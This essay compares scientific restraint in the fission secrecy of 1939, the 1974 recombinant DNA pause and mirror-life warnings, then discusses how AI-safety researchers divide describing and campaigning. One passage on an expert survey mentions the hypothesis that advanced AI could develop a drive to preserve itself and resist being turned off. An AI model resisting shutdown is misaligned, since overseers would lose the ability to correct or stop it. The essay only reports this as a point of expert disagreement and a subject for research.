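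Intelligence officers accused Rotblat of planning to give the bomb's secrets to the Soviets. He easily disproved most of their evidence, but they still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving, so he pretended it was because he was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve, and the Americans tested the bomb less than seven months later. His resignation warned nobody, whereas news of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic reached millions of people overnight. Holdren writes in *Retrospective* that no other scientist left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds.

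Rotblat asked his colleagues why they had stayed. Most often, they said they were curious whether their calculations were right and would debate the bomb's use after the test. Geoffrey Hinton gave much the same reason in 2015 for continuing to work on AI. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were happy to let others decide how to use it. He wrote this four decades later and had left the project himself, so he may have judged them too harshly.

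Joseph Rotblat had much more influence after he left the Manhattan Project. He switched to medical physics, organised a travelling exhibition about nuclear energy, and helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Yet he could not promise that he would act differently if a similar war came.

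### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making recombinant DNA, and copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University had planned such an experiment with a tumour virus but gave it up over safety concerns. Time's *Doomsday* reports that he was "really shocked" to learn two years later that other scientists were planning the same type of experiment.

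In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues published a letter in *Science* titled *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They pointed out that the bacterium they worked with, *E. coli*, often lives in the human gut and can exchange genes with other bacteria. An altered strain might spread antibiotic resistance, or perhaps even increase the incidence of cancer. They acknowledged that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated".

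"Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules", published in 1974, asked scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses into DNA that copies itself. The paper also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

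Scientists could agree to this moratorium more easily than to Szilard's plan. Berg's committee named the experiments to pause, said when people would meet to reconsider, and left most research alone. Its members included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had helped invent the methods, so nobody could dismiss it as a group of outsiders. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested but all observed the pause. No inspectors checked, however, so we know only that nobody was caught breaking it.

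In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, along with several lawyers. They agreed that most of the work should resume, with precautions that matched the risk. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in their *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, described four levels:

| Level of risk | What the experiment might produce | Some of the precautions |
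|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that scientists can assess accurately and expect to be very small | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking |
| Low | A new kind of organism that is unlikely to be more harmful or harder to treat | Only laboratory staff may enter |
| Moderate | An organism with a significant potential to cause disease or disrupt nature | Gloves, low air pressure to keep air in, microbes that grow poorly outside |
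| High | An organism that could do severe damage | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste |

The participants still wanted to postpone a few experiments, such as copying DNA from the most dangerous germs. For the others, they hoped to use special bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory, which they thought could make the work safer "by many orders of magnitude". They described their risk ratings as provisional and expected to change them.

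### Whether Asilomar worked

The NIH modeled its 1976 rules on the Asilomar guidelines. In the half century since, biologists have used recombinant DNA without causing any known epidemic, and people with diabetes have been able to take human insulin made with it since 1982.

But later research suggested that the fears were mostly exaggerated, and the NIH relaxed its rules within a few years. The lack of a disaster is therefore weak evidence that the rules prevented one, though the episode more strongly suggests that a field can start cautiously and still flourish.

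Critics say that Asilomar mainly helped scientists avoid outside regulation. Most participants were scientists with a stake in the research, and they kept to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. The NIH could impose its rules only on institutions that took its money, so private companies followed them voluntarily. Congress considered more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978, but many scientists lobbied against them, and none passed.

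People other than scientists can also help decide whether risky research goes ahead. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and MIT while a group of residents studied them. The residents then let the work go ahead with a few extra precautions, so public control does not have to lead to a ban.

Both views of Asilomar are partly right. The scientists accepted real limits, and they also helped persuade Congress that a law was unnecessary. A law written in 1977 might have kept rules based on exaggerated fears in force for decades, whereas the NIH could change its rules as the evidence improved. But a law would also have bound companies, which mattered more as the money in the field grew.

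The Asilomar statement noted that nobody had yet found a practical use for recombinant DNA, but Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech the following year. In 1977 university researchers in San Francisco, racing to copy the insulin gene, used biological material that the NIH had not yet approved, though they said they later destroyed the results and started again. The rules also did not stop Soviet weapons scientists from later creating antibiotic-resistant strains of deadly bacteria, which closely resembled the work that Berg's committee had asked everyone to postpone.

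### The warning about mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. All known life uses the same form of its main building blocks. For example, natural DNA is right-handed. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely from the opposite forms.

Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, but one could be extremely dangerous. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, explains that antibodies and antibiotics might not work against it, and that the viruses and microbes that normally limit bacteria might not recognise it. If so, it could spread through people, crops and wildlife with little to stop it. Scientists first warned about this in 1992, but the EU, the United States and China later funded projects related to mirror life, some as recently as 2019.

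In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* called for a broad discussion of the dangers of mirror bacteria and recommended that nobody create them without strong evidence that they would be safe (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, 2024). Kate Adamala, the first author, had been working towards a mirror cell and had stopped. According to the J. Craig Venter Institute's *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from "mirror bacteria"* (2024), the ability to create mirror bacteria was at least ten years away. Szilard had also raised the alarm early, but the physicists he approached were not yet convinced that there was a danger.

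Scientists returned to Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of the original conference, and mirror life was on the agenda. Further meetings followed in Paris and Manchester. Researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". Some of the signatories argue in Think Global Health that governments now need to turn this restraint into policy.

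It is harder to decide how much related research to stop. Individual mirror molecules are not alive, and they may make good drugs because they last longer in the body. But at the end of 2025 the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a group of experts, warned that progress on such molecules, combined with separate efforts to build ordinary cells from scratch, might make a mirror organism easier to create. In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board added that falling costs could increase the range of people able to try. Stopping research at an earlier stage would leave more time to react if somebody went further, but it would also give up useful medicines.

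### The rules on mirror life so far

*Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which the United States Government (2026) published in July, bars federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous. The ban includes "creation of mirror organisms", according to a footnote. Scientists who fail to report prohibited work can lose federal life science funding for up to five years.

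Like the NIH rules of 1976, the policy depends mainly on the government's power to withhold money. According to another footnote, stopping all such research in the United States would require a new law. The policy strongly encourages, but doesn't require, institutions without federal funding to follow similar procedures. Purely computational research remains mostly unrestricted. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to publish detailed guidance.

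The mirror life rule is also part of a much more controversial policy. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology's objection that the policy's broad categories will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. If a future president withdraws the policy for that reason, the mirror life rule could end too.

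Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that no government has passed a law against mirror life and that scientists disagree about a ban. In *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, Glickstein (2026) estimates that scientists might be able to create mirror life in ten to thirty years. Ireland gives the same range and knows of no group that is trying. The guide is not entirely independent of the 2024 warning, because Matthew Nicotra helped write both.

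### Comparing the three cases

| | Fission, 1939 | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Mirror life, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What scientists asked for | Keep results secret | Postpone two types of experiment | Do not build it |
| Number of actors | Two groups measuring the neutrons, and a few others close behind | Several groups, with more about to start | Few groups able to make progress |
| Money at stake | Hopes of nuclear power | No products yet, but high hopes | Little for organisms, more for mirror drugs |
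| Military value | Enormous | Some | Low for most states, since it could kill their own people |
| Distance from the capability | Results within weeks, a bomb in six years | Already possible | Ten to thirty years |
| Ability to verify | Easy to check journals, hard to check secret work | Hard to check laboratories, easier to check grants | Easy to check grants, hard to find a secret project |
| Result | Failed in 1939, partly succeeded in 1940 | Held for seven months, then gave way to rules | No known attempt to build it so far |

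Nield (2026) reports in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* that scientists may now have a way to detect mirror life. But a detector would be most useful after somebody had made a mirror organism, when it might already be too late.

Restraint was easier where the technology had little military value and nobody was yet making much money from it. It also helped that the people asking for restraint were leading researchers who would have to give something up themselves. In return for restraint, Breit offered scientists credit for delayed papers, and Berg offered them a safe way to resume their experiments.

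Szilard needed fewer groups to agree than Berg did, but a single refusal could ruin his plan, because a result is no longer secret once anyone publishes it. If twenty laboratories each independently have a 95 percent chance of complying with a request, nineteen will comply on average, so a pause on risky experiments would prevent about 95 percent of those experiments. But the chance that all twenty will keep a secret is only 0.95^20, or about 36 percent.

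Mirror life is more like fission in this respect, because one laboratory that built and released a mirror bacterium could harm everyone. So the fact that biologists kept the 1974 pause easily is a poor reason to rely on voluntary restraint once many laboratories can make mirror life.

Three cases can't show which features matter. Suppose we describe each case by five yes-or-no features, such as whether the technology has high military value, and toss a coin to decide every answer. Each feature would have a one in four chance of perfectly separating the failure of 1939 from the two apparent successes. The chance that at least one of the five would do so is

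1 − 0.75^5 ≈ 0.76

So we would probably find a feature that seemed to explain all the outcomes even if none of the features had any effect. It may also be too early to count mirror life as a success, because nobody can build it and so few people have had to give up much to forgo it.

The change between 1939 and 1940 may be better evidence, since the science and many of the people were the same. Fermi resisted secrecy both times but went along with it when others asked him to. The physicist Ernest Lawrence told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed the censorship he now accepted. The war changed his mind, which suggests that a refusal to cooperate may not be permanent. It also suggests that scientists may accept restraint more readily when it helps their own side, so the example offers little reassurance where rivals need to restrain themselves together.

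## How a research community should divide its effort

Leo Szilard worked out that a nuclear weapon might be possible, tried to keep the research secret, and campaigned over how governments should use the weapon. Few people are good at all three jobs. A research community can divide them among its members, but then someone has to decide how many people should do each one.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher explained in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) why sensible individual choices can produce a bad division of effort. He imagined chemists choosing between two methods for finding the structure of an important molecule. If each chemist picks the more promising method, they all pick the same method. The group would often do better if some of them tried the other, because the fiftieth chemist on one method usually adds less than the first on another.

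Suppose ten researchers can each work on either of two approaches, A and B. If n people work on an approach, its probability of success is 0.6 × (1 − 0.5^n) for A and 0.3 × (1 − 0.5^n) for B. If all ten choose A, their chance of success is just under 60 percent. If four of them switch to B, A's chance falls only to 59 percent, and B's rises from zero to 28 percent. If the two outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one approach succeeds is then about 71 percent.

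Kitcher noticed that ambition can spread researchers across different methods. A chemist who wants credit for a discovery has a reason to leave a crowded method, whereas one who cares only about the truth may stay. Funding can instead concentrate researchers on one approach. Much of the money for AI safety has come from one foundation, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), so if it misjudges the best approach, it could mislead much of the field.

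The argument needs a small change to apply to people who only describe a danger. Either of Kitcher's methods could find the molecule by itself, but a description prevents no harm until somebody uses it. So some people in a community can stop at description, as Robin Hanson does, if others read their work and act on it. They are also useful because they have no remedy of their own to defend, whereas a forecaster who has spent five years promoting a treaty will find it hard to report that the treaty wouldn't work.

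### Four roles for a scientist

Researchers have options besides describing and campaigning. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke distinguishes four roles that scientists can play in policy and compares them to ways of helping a visitor who wants to know where to eat.

| Role | What the visitor gets | What the scientist might do about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pure scientist | Facts about nutrition | Publish data on how fast AI is improving |
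| Science arbiter | Answers to the visitor's own questions | Tell a senator whether inspectors could find a hidden data centre |
| Issue advocate | The name of one restaurant | Campaign for a treaty |
| Honest broker | A guide to all the restaurants in town | Compare a treaty, a waiting period and a programme of software repairs |

Pielke thinks facts can settle a decision if people want the same thing and the facts are fairly certain. People who see a tornado coming only need to know whether it will hit them. But no measurement will settle an argument about abortion, because the two sides want different things. The debate over AI has features of both. Nobody wants to go extinct, but people disagree about how likely that is and how many new medicines they would give up to make it less likely. Better forecasts would mostly help with the first disagreement.

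He mainly criticizes scientists who present a political choice as though the evidence required it. For example, a forecaster might publish the risks of continuing to build AI but leave out the risks of stopping. He does not object to advocates who admit they are advocates.

An honest broker is usually a group, since one person can rarely present every option fairly. The US Congress had one such group, the Office of Technology Assessment, until it closed the office in 1995. The office's reports described several policies and the likely effects of each, generally without recommending one.

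### When more research is worth the wait

Suppose people have proposed two remedies for a danger, and only one works. If everyone works on that one, the risk falls by 10 percentage points, but if they choose the other, it doesn't fall. Their first guess has a 0.6 chance of being right, so acting on it now would reduce the risk by 6 points on average. Research would raise that chance to 0.9 but take a fifth of their effort.

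| Plan | Calculation | Average fall in risk, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the first guess | 0.6 × 10 | 6.0 |
| Do the research first, with no loss from waiting | 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 | 7.2 |
| Do the research first, and waiting halves the effect | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 | 3.6 |

Research is worthwhile only if more than two thirds of the remedy's effect survives, because 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6. The effort spent on research and the time lost both reduce that effect. The research effort already takes away a fifth, so the delay must take away less than a sixth of what is left.

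The research must also be good enough to change people's choice. If it raised their chance of being right to only 0.7, they would have 5.6 points even if waiting did no harm, and they would do better to act at once.

But a community doesn't have to wait as a single person might. A fifth of its members could do the research while the rest start on the likelier remedy, ready to switch. If the research finishes a quarter of the way through the available time, the average fall in risk is

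0.8 × (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.9) × 10 = 6.6

If the research never finishes, they still get 4.8 points. This plan is good when nobody knows how much time is left, but it assumes that people can switch, which is harder for a lobbyist who has spent years assuring politicians that one remedy will work.

For AI, the most useful research would settle disagreements that lead people to different remedies. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI and found two clusters of opinion. People in one saw future AI as a tool that its owners can turn off if it misbehaves, while people in the other expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself. Someone with the first view has little reason to support a ban on superintelligence, and someone with the second may think that anything less is useless. Experiments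 on whether AI models resist being turned off could help them choose between these remedies.

Part of the disagreement may come from not knowing the arguments. Of those surveyed, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. The least concerned people were the least familiar with such ideas. Field concludes that safety researchers should start by explaining their basic concepts. That may help, but people who aren't worried also have less reason to read about the danger. Only about a tenth of those invited took part in the survey, and most of the safety researchers who did came from one fellowship programme.

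### Whether campaigning costs scientists their credibility

A common reason for keeping description and advocacy apart is that the public may stop trusting scientists who campaign. John Kotcher and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in 2017. As Jacobs, in *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, describes it, 1,235 Americans read a short biography of a fictional Dr Dave Wilson, who was either a climate scientist or a television station's chief meteorologist. Each person then read one of six Facebook posts by him:

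1. a recent finding about carbon dioxide in the air
2. the finding, with the risks and effects of climate change
3. the pros and cons of two policies
4. a call for action that didn't say which action
5. a call to limit emissions from coal power stations
6. a call to build more nuclear power stations

Only the post about nuclear power made people rate Wilson as less credible. Just over half of Americans opposed new nuclear power stations at the time, so readers may have objected to the policy rather than to a scientist recommending one.

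This was a mild test, partly because a single Facebook post is easy to ignore. A member of the team also points out in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* that none of the posts was openly partisan, and that Wilson was an older white man, so people may tolerate more from him than from other scientists.

Most of the same researchers then tried other topics. In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) showed 2,453 Americans newspaper articles by Wilson about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. Some articles only described the danger, some also proposed a law to warn people about it, and others proposed compulsory measures. Wilson lost credibility in only one of the eight comparisons, when he proposed requiring every American to get a yearly flu shot. Three of the other proposals made him slightly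 more credible. With eight comparisons, though, a few small differences could be due to chance.

Joining a protest is riskier. Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, asked 636 Americans to compare two environmental scientists. One taught and did research, while the other organised street protests and had recently been arrested for trying to block a railway. People rated the credibility of the arrested scientist's conclusions 6.71 out of 10, compared with 8.15 for the other's. In a milder comparison with 491 people, a scientist who attended rallies and wrote to politicians seemed only slightly less competent than one who gave public lectures, and readers agreed with both about equally.

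The wording probably exaggerates the larger gap. In her description, the quieter scientist "provides evidence-based information", which would make almost anyone seem more credible. Participants also read both descriptions, so the contrast was hard to miss.

For *Out of the labs and into the streets*, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) surveyed 2,856 Americans and found that a scientist who joined a protest against oil and gas drilling was as credible as one who only endorsed it. The study had no neutral scientist for comparison, so it could not show whether taking a side affects credibility. It also found that neither endorsing the protest nor joining it made people less willing to support drilling.

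| What the scientist did | Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Called for limits on emissions from coal power | Reporting a finding | No clear change in credibility |
| Called for more nuclear power | Reporting a finding | Less credible |
| Called for compulsory flu shots | Describing the danger of flu | 0.38 lower on an 8-point scale |
| Called for a law to warn people about climate change | Describing the danger of climate change | 0.29 higher on an 8-point scale |
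| Joined a protest | Endorsing the protest | No fall in credibility |
| Attended rallies and wrote to politicians | Giving lectures and talking to the media | 0.21 lower for competence on a 7-point scale |
| Got arrested at a protest | Teaching and research | 1.44 lower on a scale from 0 to 10 |

Taking part in party politics may harm researchers' credibility more than giving policy advice does. In *Politicized scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg asked 4,000 Americans to rate fictional academics with different political views. Respondents found the politically neutral academics most credible, and found the others less credible the stronger their political posts were.

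People generally don't mind scientists giving advice. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, surveyed 71,922 people and found that only 23 percent disagreed that scientists should actively advocate for specific policies. But people may approve of advocacy in general and still distrust a scientist who advocates something they dislike.

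None of these studies was about AI, and the public may judge AI researchers differently because many work for the companies they warn about. Beall and colleagues cite earlier findings that people trust university scientists more than privately funded ones, and trust speakers more when they seem to act against their own interests. Someone like Jacob Coxon, who gave up his shares when he resigned, may therefore be more convincing than a colleague who gives the same warning and stays.

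Scientists also worry that campaigning will make their colleagues doubt their objectivity, according to *Advocacy*, which is based on interviews with 47 climate scientists. None of these experiments tested whether it does. *Values in environmental research* found some evidence that scientists who acknowledge their values lose credibility. But Pielke objects to scientists hiding their opinions, and people who find out later will have a better reason for distrust.

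So a research community doesn't have to keep out of politics to be believed. Most of its members can explain a danger and recommend a popular measure with little risk to their credibility. Making an unpopular demand or getting arrested is riskier, partly because the loss of trust extends to colleagues. In the study by Thürmer and colleagues, reading about the arrested scientist also lowered trust in other scientists in the same field, from 5.52 to 5.13 out of 7. It helps to have some respected people who stay out of such campaigns and whom a sceptical official can ask about the facts.

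### How three AI groups chose

MIRI has changed its view of its role several times. It began in 2000 as an attempt to build advanced AI, before Yudkowsky became convinced that alignment was a serious problem. By its own account, it shifted its focus in about 2006 to building communities of people concerned with such risks, in 2013 to the mathematical theory of alignment, and in 2017 to research that involved more engineering.

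MIRI then made public communication and policy its priority because, according to its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to stop frontier AI development. Malo Bourgon, in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, attributes the greater hope to the release of ChatGPT and the public discussion that followed. Duleba (2024) states in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that the aim is to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

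One reader of Bourgon's announcement predicted that MIRI would fail to influence politicians but succeed in discouraging technical research. The second half looks wrong so far, since Anthropic alone is moving more than 100 people to safety and security. Kitcher's argument also supports MIRI's switch to advocacy, because several companies and universities were already working on alignment in 2023, while few organisations were openly asking governments to halt AI.

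Another reader asked how to divide effort between campaigning for a halt and preparing to use one. MIRI's leaders hoped that a halt would give people time to become more intelligent, perhaps by uploading human minds to computers, which would make them better able to solve alignment. The reader argued that if the halt might be short, researchers should start building the field of uploading beforehand. Uploading is probably decades away, but the argument applies equally to alignment. If governments agreed to a one-year pause and researchers spent the first nine months hiring and training people, they would have only three months left for research.

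MIRI still does research, but mostly on how governments could control AI. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) reports six new papers by its technical governance team, along with a news channel called AI StopWatch. Some of MIRI's other work is closer to advocacy, such as a memo updated in October 2026 that collects statements showing that China wants to cooperate on AI. Advocates are entitled to select evidence this way, but a government would also need to see the statements that suggest otherwise.

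The AI Futures Project moved more gradually from describing to recommending. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, has two endings. In one, companies keep racing and AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, they slow down enough to make AI safe, though a small group ends up with enormous power. The writers, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, said they were trying to be accurate and were not recommending either ending as a plan.

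This separation let people take the forecast seriously without first agreeing on a policy. Vice President J. D. Vance said he had read it. It also made the forecast easier to criticise on its own terms. A physicist who writes under the name titotal found serious faults in the model behind its dates, and the group made corrections. At the end of 2025 the group released a new model, which predicted that coding would be fully automated about three years later than the old model had. The later date was awkward for people who wanted urgent action, so publishing it is some evidence of honesty.

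Since then the group has used its model to judge other people's proposals, and Lifland and his colleagues openly support a pause. Their forecasts and recommendations are now less separate, but outsiders can still check one without the other, as Gould and Bostock did by running the model themselves.

Epoch AI has stayed closest to pure description. Founded in 2022, it collects data on AI models, their test scores and the computing power companies use to train them. Governments, journalists and AI companies use its work. In April 2025, co-founder Tamay Besiroglu left with Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett to start the automation company Mechanize.

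Some people who had supported Epoch because they were worried about AI felt betrayed. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, took the news as a sign that Epoch's research had been contributing to work on more capable AI. Epoch's defenders could reply that it published its data for everyone and can't control where its staff work next. The data are also equally accurate whatever the researchers hope will happen. But those hopes can affect which questions they study, and a chart of falling computing costs may be more useful to an investor than to a regulator. A funder who wants to reduce a danger should ask whether a description is true and who is likely to use it.

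### Whether the warnings sped up AI

Critics of the AI safety movement argue that it helped create the AI race it feared. In 2010 Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg met the investor Peter Thiel through a conference run by MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, and Thiel became an early investor in their company, DeepMind. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI the next year, partly because they feared that Google would control advanced AI. In 2021 former OpenAI employees who were worried about safety founded Anthropic, which is now one of OpenAI's strongest rivals. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, had done more than anyone to speed up AGI.

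Safety research has also made AI more profitable. Researchers concerned about alignment helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. OpenAI later used this method to make ChatGPT helpful enough for a mass market, and investment in AI grew enormously.

One reply is that all this would have happened anyway. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method, argued in 2023 that other researchers would soon have found something similar and that safety researchers needed the method before they could study harder problems. Cheaper computing power would probably have led somebody to build large language models too. But this might have happened several years later. If the movement brought dangerous AI forward by two years, it lost as much time as Amodei hoped to gain by slowing down.

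Another reply is that the movement put worried people inside the leading companies. Without them, the same technology might have come from companies with weaker safety teams, and employees might not have warned the public in 2026. This is plausible, but nobody can observe what would have happened if those people had stayed away. People who make this argument often work for the companies or own shares in them.

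The criticism is strongest against members of the movement who founded or funded AI companies or improved their products. Those who only described the danger deserve less of it, but still some. Anyone who says that a machine could take over the world implies that it would be extremely powerful, and some listeners will want to build it. Altman said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI. A community can't completely prevent its warnings from having this effect, but it can avoid funding the work it warns against, and it can call for limits when it describes the danger.

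### Signs that the division has gone wrong

An honest campaigner's estimates of the risk from AI should sometimes fall, because anyone who expects to be more worried next year should be more worried now. If rises and falls were equally likely, eight rises in a row would happen by chance only once in 256 times. Such a run is a good reason to ask someone outside the campaign to check the forecasts, though it doesn't prove dishonesty, because AI has repeatedly surprised people. Campaigners should also keep a public record of their old forecasts, including the embarrassing ones.

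In 1954 American tobacco companies set up a committee to study smoking and health, and for decades they said that the question needed more research. Well-meaning researchers can also prolong analysis indefinitely, because their skills and salaries depend on studying the problem. Before they start, they should say which result would change their advice and when they will give that advice, even if they are still unsure.

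**Remedies for a danger that nobody has checked.** In 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of swine flu, and American officials feared a pandemic like the one in 1918. Some experts suggested making a vaccine and storing it until the virus spread. The government instead vaccinated more than 40 million people. The pandemic never came, and officials stopped the programme after some of the people vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis. Storing the vaccine would have kept most of its benefit while people checked whether the virus was spreading. Holding a remedy back works only if there is enough time to use it once the danger is clear, and there might not be with a fast-spreading virus or a rapidly improving AI.

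**Dependence on the industry.** In late 2024 Epoch released FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems for testing AI. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned only afterwards that OpenAI had paid for the work and could see most of the problems and answers. Besiroglu, who was still at Epoch, admitted that Epoch should have been more open. Donors can have the same conflict of interest. Jaan Tallinn, one of the largest individual donors to AI safety, led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. Groups that describe AI companies should publish who funds them, what those funders can see in advance and whether they can block a result. They should also have enough money from elsewhere to survive publishing something an AI company strongly objects to.
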